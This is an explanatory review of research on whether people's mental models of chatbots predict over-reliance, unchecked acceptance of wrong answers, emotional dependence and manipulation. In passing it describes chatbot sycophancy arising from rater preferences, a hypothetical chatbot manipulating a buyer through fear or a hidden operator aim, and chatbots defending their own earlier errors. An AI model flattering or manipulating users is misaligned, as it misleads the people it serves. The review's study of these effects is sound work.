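# Do users' mental models of chatbots predict their vulnerability to manipulation?

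## What a mental model of a chatbot is and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that companies build from very large collections of writing. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 52% of American adults used a chatbot of this kind by March 2025.

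A mental model of a chatbot is a user's working picture of what it is, what it can do and how it behaves. People can use a chatbot without being taught how it works, so they form this picture from what appears on the screen, from films and the news, and from older technology that looks similar. One user pictures a search engine that writes in full sentences, another an assistant with a good memory, or a friend. These pictures seem likely to affect how people use a chatbot. Someone who thinks it fetches its answers from a database of facts has little reason to check them, and someone who thinks it cares has a reason to return to it when lonely. Whether people really behave this way needs evidence, which is easy to misread without knowing what the researchers measured.

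### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes mental models as partial, changing and sometimes inaccurate. An inaccurate mental model still lets a user guess what the system will do next and act on that guess.

A functional model is knowledge of how to use a system, while a structural model is knowledge of how it works inside. Many people can write a letter on a computer but have no idea what to do when it won't switch on, so they have a functional model and little of a structural one. Rismani and colleagues take this distinction from Todd Kulesza's research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest songs or films. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) takes the terms from earlier research on mental models and adds an experiment on whether ordinary people can acquire a structural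 model of a recommender system.

The researchers built an internet radio station that chose songs and accepted corrections from the listener, and gave it to 62 people for five days. Half the participants had a 15-minute lesson in the controls. The other half had the same lesson plus 15 minutes on how the station worked, including how the program determines that two artists are similar. Participants with the longer lesson scored higher on a test of how the station worked, on both the first day and the fifth. Neither group's average changed significantly over that time, so using the station did not make up for the missing explanation. This may not hold for every technology. Kulesza and colleagues note that people who use gesture-recognition software repeatedly do learn the main points of how it works.

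*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The distinction is useful for chatbots because the most common one-line explanation of them, that they predict the next word, is sound but badly incomplete.

When nobody has explained a technology to them, people make sense of it with a folk theory, an informal account that is often partly wrong. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the style of the explanation, not the education of the person who holds it. An engineer can hold both a folk theory and a technical account of chatbots.

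### What an accurate structural model contains

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one (either the most likely or a weighted random draw among the likely ones), adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The ability comes from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives more probability to whatever came next. Afterwards the weights hold a compressed, lossy record of that text rather than the pages themselves.

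A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. They then have people rate competing answers and train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both steps change the same weights that carry the model's knowledge. Raters sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, which is a likely source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

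Users interact with a product built around the model. The company that operates the product can place hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, and these may set a tone, a name or a list of subjects to avoid. The product may also search the web, filter replies, and store notes about the user to insert into later conversations. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so if a chatbot "remembers" the name of someone's dog, the name is either in the current conversation or in those notes.

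### What users believe

Many people have an inaccurate mental model of how chatbots produce answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research. In the survey, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, and 51% knew that such systems make things up. Asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% correctly said it guesses the next words from learned patterns, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes the answer.

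Experience did not help much. Among regular users, 27% picked word prediction and 44% the database, the same as everyone else. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know that AI invents things (49% against 52%), but the gap is too small to be reliable. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, could say what the letters LLM stand for. That question tests vocabulary more than understanding, but the pattern, like the radio experiment, suggests that people can use a system every day without learning how it works.

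The reanalysis suggests that the database belief may cause unwarranted trust in chatbots. Its figures cannot show whether the belief has this effect, because they cover what people believe and not whether they accept wrong answers.

The database question is further complicated because many chatbots now do look things up. In the interviews reported in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot most often pictured a search engine that summarises its results. They were partly right, since Copilot does draw on Bing searches, but they disagreed about what the summary contained. One thought it was something like the top five Google results. They knew the answers could be false, yet they often checked them with the same search engines they believed had produced them. Such a check can help, since the page may turn out not to contain the claim,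 but it is less independent than it feels. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards for the public, explains fairly well that the model itself has no lookup, that a product may add a search from outside, and that what the model generates need not match what the search finds.

Products also differ and keep changing, so a belief that is true of one chatbot can be false of another. For example, one chatbot can access a company's internal documents but not the internet, while another can open files on the user's own machine. A user who switches products can therefore acquire a misconception by keeping the same beliefs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) analyzed logs of programming conversations and identified eight kinds of misconception that showed reliably in the wording of users' requests. The paper cautions that these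 are inferences, because logs do not record what users believed.

Surveys and logs start from the researcher's categories, but in focus groups people can use their own. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyses focus group discussions to examine how laypeople explain chatbots whose workings they cannot see. According to Lin's summary, these folk theories shape how people use the chatbot.

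The largest collection of people's beliefs about AI in their own words consists of metaphors. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month, between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). A friend accounted for 2%, a god for 1% and a thief for 0.5%. Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, while perceived competence fell by 8%. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

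Only 9% of the people Cheng and colleagues asked came up with a search engine unprompted, or 14% counting those who said a library or an encyclopedia, whereas 45% of respondents to the Searchlight survey chose the database when they saw it on a list. The surveys have different dates, and Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, but much of the gap probably comes from the form of the question. With a multiple-choice question, people may pick up a belief they didn't have before. The broad word "AI" is also a problem. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 Americans which technology it first brings to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, so respondents to the same question may be thinking of quite different things.

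Some users think of chatbots in social terms. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, one pupil compares generative AI to a friend who is always there, and another compares it to a psychologist who analyses what we tell it. In Rainie's survey, 49% of adults who use language models said the models are smarter than they themselves are.

### Six misconceptions

Lin's taxonomy lists six misconceptions, each of which starts from something true and stretches it too far.

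Half of these misconceptions concern statistics. People who say that language models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots", mistake pretraining, which consists of predicting the next word, for the finished product, which has had further training and may be able to search, run programs and act on the results. A model learns a spread of possible continuations from the whole range of its training text, rather than the average of the internet, as some people say. Bland answers come mostly from the settings and training that a company chose. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, but most of what they generate recombines patterns from many sources. The belief that they memorise their training data and recite it is similar to the database belief.

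Users may believe that a chatbot learns from every conversation and remembers everything about them, or that it remembers nothing. Either belief can be badly wrong, depending on what the product stores. Lin advises asking whether the information is in the model's weights, the current conversation or the company's records.

The next belief is that fine-tuning and RLHF are a removable safety filter over a neutral core. Lin's counterexample is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The official app has filters that interrupt answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but part of the censorship is in the weights, so outside groups had to retrain or edit the model to reduce it.

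The last misconception also pairs two opposite views, that language models think as humans do and that they understand nothing at all. According to Lin, both confuse being able to do tasks with having agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of one's own.

Lin's paper is conceptual and has no data on how many people hold each misconception or what happens to those who do. Its list does show a weakness in the surveys. "Guessing what words come next" is the right answer in the Searchlight questionnaire, so a person who thinks a chatbot does *nothing more* than that would be marked correct while holding the first misconception on the list. The paired opposites on the list also make these beliefs harder to correct, since a lesson that talks someone out of "it remembers everything" may leave them believing "it remembers nothing". The beliefs about memory and mind seem most likely to matter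 for emotional dependence. The filter belief could matter for manipulation, because a user who thinks that training on human ratings only removed some bad language has no particular reason to suspect that it also produced the chatbot's agreeable tone.

### Three instruments, and why they disagree

Researchers measure what people believe about AI mainly through knowledge tests, self-ratings, and questions about what kind of mind those people see in the system.

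A knowledge test has right answers. In the radio experiment Kulesza and colleagues asked six questions, each with four options, and scored them by correctness and confidence together:

score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness is +1 or −1, and confidence runs from 1 to 4 according to how many options the participant could rule out. A participant who is right and certain every time scores +24, one who is wrong and certain every time scores −24, and one who is wrong but guessing every time scores −6. Penalizing confident errors more heavily seems right, because people are more likely to act on them than on vague ones. In their 2013 study, the same group instead scored spoken explanations by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

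Self-ratings are easier to collect than test scores but much less trustworthy. After the first lesson in the radio experiment, participants who had learned only the controls rated their confidence in their own account of the station at 4.5 out of 7, while those whose longer lesson also explained the station rated theirs at 5.6. Five days later the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3, so the two groups felt they understood the station about equally well, although the gap in their test scores remained. It therefore matters whether a study measures AI literacy (knowledge of AI and skill in using it) objectively, with a test, or through self-ratings.

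Mind-attribution scales measure how far a person believes that a chatbot has mental capacities such as intentions, memory or feelings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that psychologists often divide these capacities into agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (feeling, pain, pleasure, consciousness). A user can rate a chatbot high on one and at zero on the other. Lin holds that current models have no human-like understanding or consciousness, while Freire and colleagues treat the capacities that people ascribe to AI as an open question. The scales work the same whoever is right, because they record what the user believes and don't mark answers as correct or incorrect.

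People may not be able to report such beliefs, however. Some treat computers as social beings without realising that they see them as human-like. This was a reason for Cheng and colleagues to collect metaphors, which they then scored by machine. For a phrase such as "AI is a teacher", a language model estimates how probable the sentence is with "he" or "she" in place of "AI" and how probable with "it". The score is

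A = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

and anything above zero counts as human-like. The method gets round people's reluctance to admit that they think of software as a person. It also picks up habits of speech that may mean very little.

The three instruments can therefore produce different results for the same user. For example, a programmer might be able to explain pretraining, rate her own knowledge of AI as middling, and feel during a long conversation that the chatbot understands her. These results are consistent because the test measures facts she can retrieve, the self-rating measures her confidence, and the mind scale measures an impression that fluent language produces. Users formed such impressions even of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and Freire and colleagues argue that knowing one is dealing with a computer may not be enough to prevent them. So when two studies conflict on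 whether "understanding AI" protects people, it is worth checking which of these each study measured before looking for a deeper reason.

### The four outcomes

The question is whether mental models predict four things that might happen to a user, the first of which is accepting wrong answers. Reliance is acting on a chatbot's output, and over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong or unsuitable. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a chatbot will help users reach their goals. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. People in a hurry rely on things they do not much trust, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute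 for observing what someone does with a wrong answer.

Failing to verify a chatbot's output is a separate outcome from over-relying on it. Verification means comparing the output with something else before acting on it. A user may verify badly and still over-rely, and someone who never verifies has not over-relied if the answers happen to be correct.

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Over-reliance can happen in a single exchange, but dependence builds over weeks or months. Ibrahim and colleagues add that either can occur without the other.

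The remaining outcome is influence. Persuasion is a change of belief, attitude or choice that a conversation brings about. Manipulation is influence that works through hidden aims, deception or exploited weaknesses. If a chatbot gives a user sound evidence that their tyres are unsafe and the user buys new ones, it has persuaded them, to their benefit. It would be manipulating them if the operator had secretly instructed it to favour one brand, or if it played on the user's fear for their children to close the sale, even if the new tyres were fine. Manipulation in this sense does not require the chatbot to want anything, because the hidden aim can be the operator's. Most experiments can measure only how far people's opinions moved, and a large movement does not by itself show that anyone was harmed. The belief that might be expected to help users most here is persuasion knowledge, which is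 a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them and of how.

### What it means for a belief to predict an outcome

In the weakest sense, a belief predicts an outcome if the two are correlated. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation between people that the belief accounts for. For a correlation of 0.2, that share is 4%. The other 96% comes from personality, the task, the chatbot, mood, or noise in the measurement. At this correlation, if scores for both the belief and the outcome are bell-shaped, about 56 of 100 users who are above average on the belief will be above average on the outcome, compared with 44 of 100 who are below average on the belief. With no correlation, both numbers would be 50. A difference of that size can matter across a large population, but it is almost useless for identifying which individuals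 are at risk.

In the metaphor study, age, gender, race, frequency of AI use and the date of the survey accounted for 12% of the variation in trust in AI. Adding the metaphors raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding the warmth, competence and human-likeness of those metaphors raised it by another 6. That is a respectable result for a half-sentence answer, but the outcome was trust, which is an attitude, not a behaviour.

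Cheng and colleagues also say that their data cannot show cause. Each person answered once, when many had already used AI, so their beliefs may have resulted from that use. For example, someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may have started because it seemed to understand, or may have come to think so during the year. Their answers to a questionnaire at the end of the year would look the same in both cases. Kulesza and colleagues had the same problem in their radio station study. Among participants given the longer lesson, those whose understanding improved most also made more use of the controls for adjusting and inspecting the station's choices (r = 0.39, about 15% of the variation). Better understanding may have led to more adjusting, or people may have learned by adjusting. The researchers favour the first explanation because the other group showed no such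 correlation. This evidence is only suggestive, since the lesson may have been what allowed people to learn from their adjustments.

Measuring the belief before use shows that it came before the behaviour, though a third factor, such as loneliness or schooling, could still drive both. A stronger method is to change the belief at random. A researcher gives some participants a mechanistic explanation (an account of how a language model is trained and produces text), gives the rest something else, and compares what they do afterwards. Rismani and colleagues did this with two instructional videos for a writing assistant. Because participants were assigned to the videos at random, a difference in behaviour beyond what chance would produce must come from the videos. The change in belief may not be the cause, however, because a video can also make people more confident or more eager to please the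 experimenter.

Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of a cause's effect runs through another variable, called a mediator. Suppose a lesson lowers people's belief that a chatbot works like a database by half a point on some scale, and people who score one point lower on that scale accept 0.4 fewer wrong answers. The effect that runs through the belief is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 fewer wrong answers per person. Only the half-point drop comes from the random assignment. The 0.4 is a correlation between people, and other differences between them could explain it. A properly randomised experiment can therefore still have only correlational evidence for why the lesson worked.

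A moderator is a variable that makes an effect larger or smaller. For example, a warning might halve the number of wrong answers that beginners accept but have no effect on people who use chatbots every day. Experience would then moderate the warning's effect, and the average effect across all users would not be accurate for either group.

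## Knowledge of AI and over-reliance on its answers

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) ran seven studies and mostly found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or to have it used for them. Before the studies, the researchers surveyed four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, and between 64% and 74% of each group expected the opposite, that people who know more about AI would be keener to use it. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with a new AI product, and all 36 chose customers who know more about AI.

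If this is right, the people with the least accurate mental models may also use AI most, and so encounter more of its mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether they are also more likely to believe those mistakes.

### Willingness to use AI

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with objective tests. They wrote one 25-question test themselves and had ChatGPT and Claude draft another with 17 questions. The questions cover how AI works, where companies use it, good practice and regulation, so a high score reflects more than a structural model.

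In one study, 234 undergraduates took the longer test, read a one-page report written by ChatGPT, and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. They answered on a scale from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its work as written). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower. A student who scored one standard deviation above the average would give a rating about 0.36 points lower than one who scored one standard deviation below it.

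The researchers also found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to it in two surveys. In one, 401 online workers reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. In the other, a nationally representative sample of 1,006 Americans said whether they would rather have a person or an AI do tasks such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. In the five studies that compare individuals on a single measure of receptivity, the correlations between knowledge and receptivity work out at between −0.07 and −0.32. Knowledge therefore accounts for between about 0.5% and 10% of the variation in receptivity, so many people don't fit the pattern.

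Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that those with less AI expertise were more receptive to AI, even after controlling for schooling, income and life expectancy. This is the weakest of the seven studies on this question, because its measure of literacy draws on things like AI job titles and online programming activity. The number of AI engineers in a country is a poor guide to what an ordinary person there knows.

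Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI want it more because it seems magical to them. Someone who sees a program predict which jokes people will find funny may assume that this takes a sense of humour, and feel awe that a machine has one. They would have less reason for awe if they knew that the program matches patterns in data. Participants who scored lower on AI knowledge agreed more with statements such as that AI seems like wizardry or conjures answers out of thin air.

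They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link this belief explains. In the representative sample, each extra correct answer was associated with 0.10 points lower receptivity on a seven-point scale, and seeing AI as magical accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of that, or perhaps a tenth to a third of the link. In another sample of 1,000 people, the link was much smaller, at 0.04 points. There, seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe at it accounted for between 0.02 and 0.05 points, which could be all of it. Every step in these estimates is correlational, since they did not randomly vary anyone's knowledge. People who already like AI may call it magical because they like it.

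In that sample of 1,000, low scorers also rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and feared it more, so their enthusiasm did not come from thinking that AI performs especially well. This matters for over-reliance because people who believe a chatbot is usually right have a direct reason to accept its answers unchecked. It is less clear that awe, which gives people a reason to use a chatbot, also makes them believe a particular answer.

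Across 26 tasks, Tully and colleagues also found that the link was weaker for tasks that people considered objective. For their last study, they built ten pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair came from the same line of work, but only one seemed to need human qualities. In news, for example, they paired writing an opinionated editorial with fact-checking sources. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on tasks like the editorial and raised it by 0.08 on tasks like the fact-checking. People who know more about AI seem to distinguish more sharply between jobs they would give it and jobs they wouldn't, rather than simply liking it less.

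### The reanalysis

The study of the 401 online workers is especially useful because it covers what people remembered doing, while most of the other studies cover what people would prefer. However, the researchers averaged five very different kinds of tool into one score: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website designers, and health apps for things like meditation. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, took the public data and separated the writing assistants from the rest.

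About two thirds of the participants had used a writing assistant, but for each of the other tools, 65% to 78% had never used it. Inouzhe Valdes therefore used an ordered logit model, which treats the answers as ranked categories from "never" to "weekly" without assuming that the steps between them are equal. In this model, a coefficient of zero means no difference in the odds of being in a higher category of use, and a coefficient of −0.090 means that the odds are about 9% lower for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy.

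For writing assistants, the coefficient was −0.090 (p = .387) with controls for age, income, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and gender, so the link could easily be due to chance. With Tully and colleagues' controls, which leave out age and income but include readiness to adopt new technology, the coefficient was −0.290 (p = .010), an odds ratio of about 0.75. That analysis has 379 participants because 22 had no score for technology readiness. For the other tools, the coefficients were −0.377 and −0.502, both very unlikely to be due to chance.

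It is hard to say which set of controls is better. Technology readiness is associated with both higher literacy and more use of AI, so leaving it out may hide part of a negative link. But using AI may also make people readier to adopt technology, in which case controlling for readiness would distort the result. Inouzhe Valdes concludes only that the link for text AI is weaker and less stable than the link for the other tools, not that it is zero. He chose to split the tools after the data were public, and his analysis does not address the other six studies or the account of magic. Still, the link is least certain for the only item that includes chatbots, which is a serious problem for anyone interested in them.

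Careless answering could also produce part of this pattern. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will do badly on a knowledge test and will also report using tools that most people have never used, such as meditation apps and website designers. This would link low scores to high use, most strongly for the least popular tools. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Tully and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks from their study of 26 tasks and still found that low scorers were more receptive.

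### From using a chatbot to believing its mistakes

Willingness to use a chatbot is not yet vulnerability to it. The number of wrong answers that a person accepts depends on three things:

wrong answers accepted = answers sought × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted

A less gullible person can be misled more often if they ask a chatbot more questions. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person who asks 20 questions a day and accepts half of the wrong answers will accept one wrong answer a day. A person who asks five and believes everything will accept one every two days.

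Receptivity concerns only how many answers people seek from AI. The essay study comes closest to measuring the share of wrong answers they accept, since its scale distinguishes students who would fact-check the chatbot's essay from those who would hand it in as written. But Tully and colleagues analysed the average rating and whether students would use the tool at all, and neither isolates fact-checking. Their paired tasks suggest that people who know more about AI may be more exposed to its mistakes for some tasks. These people were more willing than those who know less to have AI check sources for a news outlet, where a mistake could lead it to publish a falsehood.

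To learn who accepts wrong answers, researchers have to supply some and watch what people do with them.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Those who agreed had an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

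Kim and colleagues chose people with different levels of knowledge about language models, and their recordings show how a mental model might affect reliance. Many participants took the reasons ChatGPT gave for an answer as a description of how it had reached that answer. One person with little technical knowledge thought its step-by-step working made this very clear. Some of the more knowledgeable participants disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was trained to give answers that look like explanations because people find those useful. The sceptics' view is more convincing, because a language model can generate a plausible justification that has little to do with the computation behind its answer. But at least four of the eight participants classed as highly knowledgeable also treated the explanations as somewhat faithful to how ChatGPT had reached its answers.

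With 16 participants, the study cannot show whether this belief leads people to accept more wrong answers. In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's answers but did not try to change users' beliefs. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants did not find out whether they had been right.

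| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed with a correct answer | Participants who agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare correct ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely. Some participants would have given the wrong answer without seeing Theta's response. The table therefore exaggerates how often a chatbot misleads people, but its rows can still be compared because the researchers assigned the types of answer to the questions at random.

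An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but users can't count on that elsewhere.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations didn't. This comparison is weaker than the others because only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, and the difference could be due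 to the questions they belonged to. If the difference is real, it suggests that people can catch some errors by reading closely, without knowing anything about language models. But most people seem to miss or ignore the contradictions.

Confident wording can mislead people in a similar way. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three language models to express a degree of certainty when answering multiple-choice questions in five languages. When GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, expressed near-total certainty, it was wrong about 15% of the time. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 got 39% and 49% of such answers wrong. These models date from 2024 and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a certain-sounding answer is still weak evidence that the model is right.

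The researchers then showed bilingual people the start of a chatbot's answer to a hard geography question, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied less on hedged answers, as they should. But they were more willing to rely on an answer that began with an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge seems to mean less. The same people, with the same knowledge of AI, judged answers in both languages, so part of their reliance must have come from habits of interpreting other people. A lesson on language models would not obviously change those habits.

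In conversation, a detailed explanation usually means that the speaker has thought about the question, and a confident tone usually means that they are sure. A user's mental model of a chatbot could fail if it includes the same assumptions, because the user would then overestimate what the chatbot knows. Being able to explain next-word prediction may not prevent this.

### Who follows a chatbot that is wrong

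Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied individual differences by giving people problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting one to others, always with a short, confident rationale.

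In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, with or without a chatbot. Those without one solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

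Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The term slightly overstates the evidence, because the experiment recorded people's answers and can't distinguish someone who read the chatbot's rationale carefully and was misled by it from someone who just copied the number. The 79.8% also includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, since participants without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large given that participants were free to ignore the chatbot.

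Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following the chatbot. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. A person who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would then follow about 93%. Each extra standard deviation of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, multiplied the odds by 0.23, which would lower the same person's rate from 80% to about 48%. People who dislike uncertainty and want a firm answer were more likely to follow wrong advice. Those who enjoy thinking hard consulted the chatbot less often, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

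In the second experiment, which put some of its 485 participants under time pressure, trust again predicted following the chatbot and intelligence did not. The result for intelligence may not be a failure to replicate, because the analysis combined good advice with bad. Intelligent participants should reject more of the bad advice and accept the good, and these effects could cancel out. Trust makes people follow both kinds of advice, so combining them would not hide its effect.

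Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the problems, so the correlation between trust and over-reliance may partly reflect an effect of reliance on trust. Someone who had just taken five answers from the chatbot, without knowing that two were wrong, might report trusting AI partly because the session seemed to go well. This makes the result weaker evidence that beliefs predict over-reliance. The same problem is less likely to explain the result for intelligence, since taking a chatbot's advice for a few minutes is unlikely to change how someone does on a reasoning test.

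Shaw and Nave did not measure knowledge of AI, so their experiments cannot show whether people who do well on Tully and colleagues' tests would have caught more of the errors. It is a pity they left out such a test, because it would have been easy to add and would have let them compare AI knowledge with intelligence as predictors. Among Tully and colleagues' online workers, AI literacy and general knowledge had a correlation of 0.51. If people who know about AI do turn out to reject more wrong answers, the reason might be that they are good at solving problems or know more facts, and their understanding of chatbots might add very little.

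The third experiment comes closer to testing belief, because it gave some participants evidence that the chatbot makes mistakes. About half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer they gave, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

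The experiment combined feedback with money, so it doesn't show that an accurate functional model of a chatbot is enough to make people rely on it more sensibly. The same participants also did much better on a problem that they had to solve without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%), so they may just have been trying harder. Even with both the motive and the evidence to be careful, they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. A person can learn that a chatbot is often wrong and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong without working out the problem.

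Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, found something similar in more ordinary tasks. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, and recorded every click and keystroke. People who let more errors into their final work tended to skip the task description and paste in large blocks of the chatbot's text. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it anyway. These users had the suspicion that a good mental model is supposed to provide, but they checked it with the chatbot that had made the error. That kind of check is reasonable with a person who might have misspoken, but much less useful with a chatbot, which may generate arguments for its earlier answer.

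### Whether knowledge makes people overconfident

People who know little about AI may accept too much from it, but knowing more could also lead to over-reliance. Someone who knows a good deal about AI might feel so well equipped to spot its errors that they stop looking for them.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering, and afterwards estimated how many they had got right. They averaged about 13, three points better than an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points.

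Without AI, people who do badly on such problems tend to overestimate themselves the most, while the best performers tend to underestimate themselves, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT, so overestimation no longer depended on how well a person had done. They repeated the study with 452 people, adding a comparison group that worked without AI and a payment for accurately judging one's own performance, and found the same pattern of results.

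Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is weaker evidence that knowledge can backfire than it first appears, because the researchers measured literacy with a 31-item questionnaire on which people rate their own understanding of AI, their ability to assess it critically and their skill in using it. People who think well of their own abilities will rate their AI literacy highly and also guess that they did well on the logic problems. The two answers would then be correlated even if AI knowledge had no effect.

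The link with inaccuracy is almost automatic, because when nearly everyone overestimates their score, anything that raises their estimates without improving their scores makes the estimates less accurate. Someone who scores 13 and guesses 17 is off by four, while a more confident person with the same score who guesses 18 is off by five. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire at the end of a session averaging 42 minutes, when apparently successful work with ChatGPT could have raised their opinion of their own skill.

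The finding is still worth taking seriously, but only as a finding about self-rated literacy. In Kulesza and colleagues' radio experiment, people who had learned only the controls grew more confident with use but no more knowledgeable, and the same may be true of regular chatbot users. If so, many of the people who feel best able to judge a chatbot's answers would only be used to it, and their confidence would be a poor guide to whether they need help.

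Overestimating one's score is also different from over-reliance. Fernandes and colleagues measured how people misjudged their own scores, and a person can do that without accepting more wrong answers than anyone else. The connection is probably indirect. People who believe they got 17 out of 20 see little reason to check their work, so they leave in mistakes they could have found.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI systems. The study cannot establish this because it did not test what its participants knew, but the suggestion is plausible. Someone who knows how companies train language models has good reason to expect mistakes in general, yet still has to work through a logic problem to catch a mistake in the model's answer.

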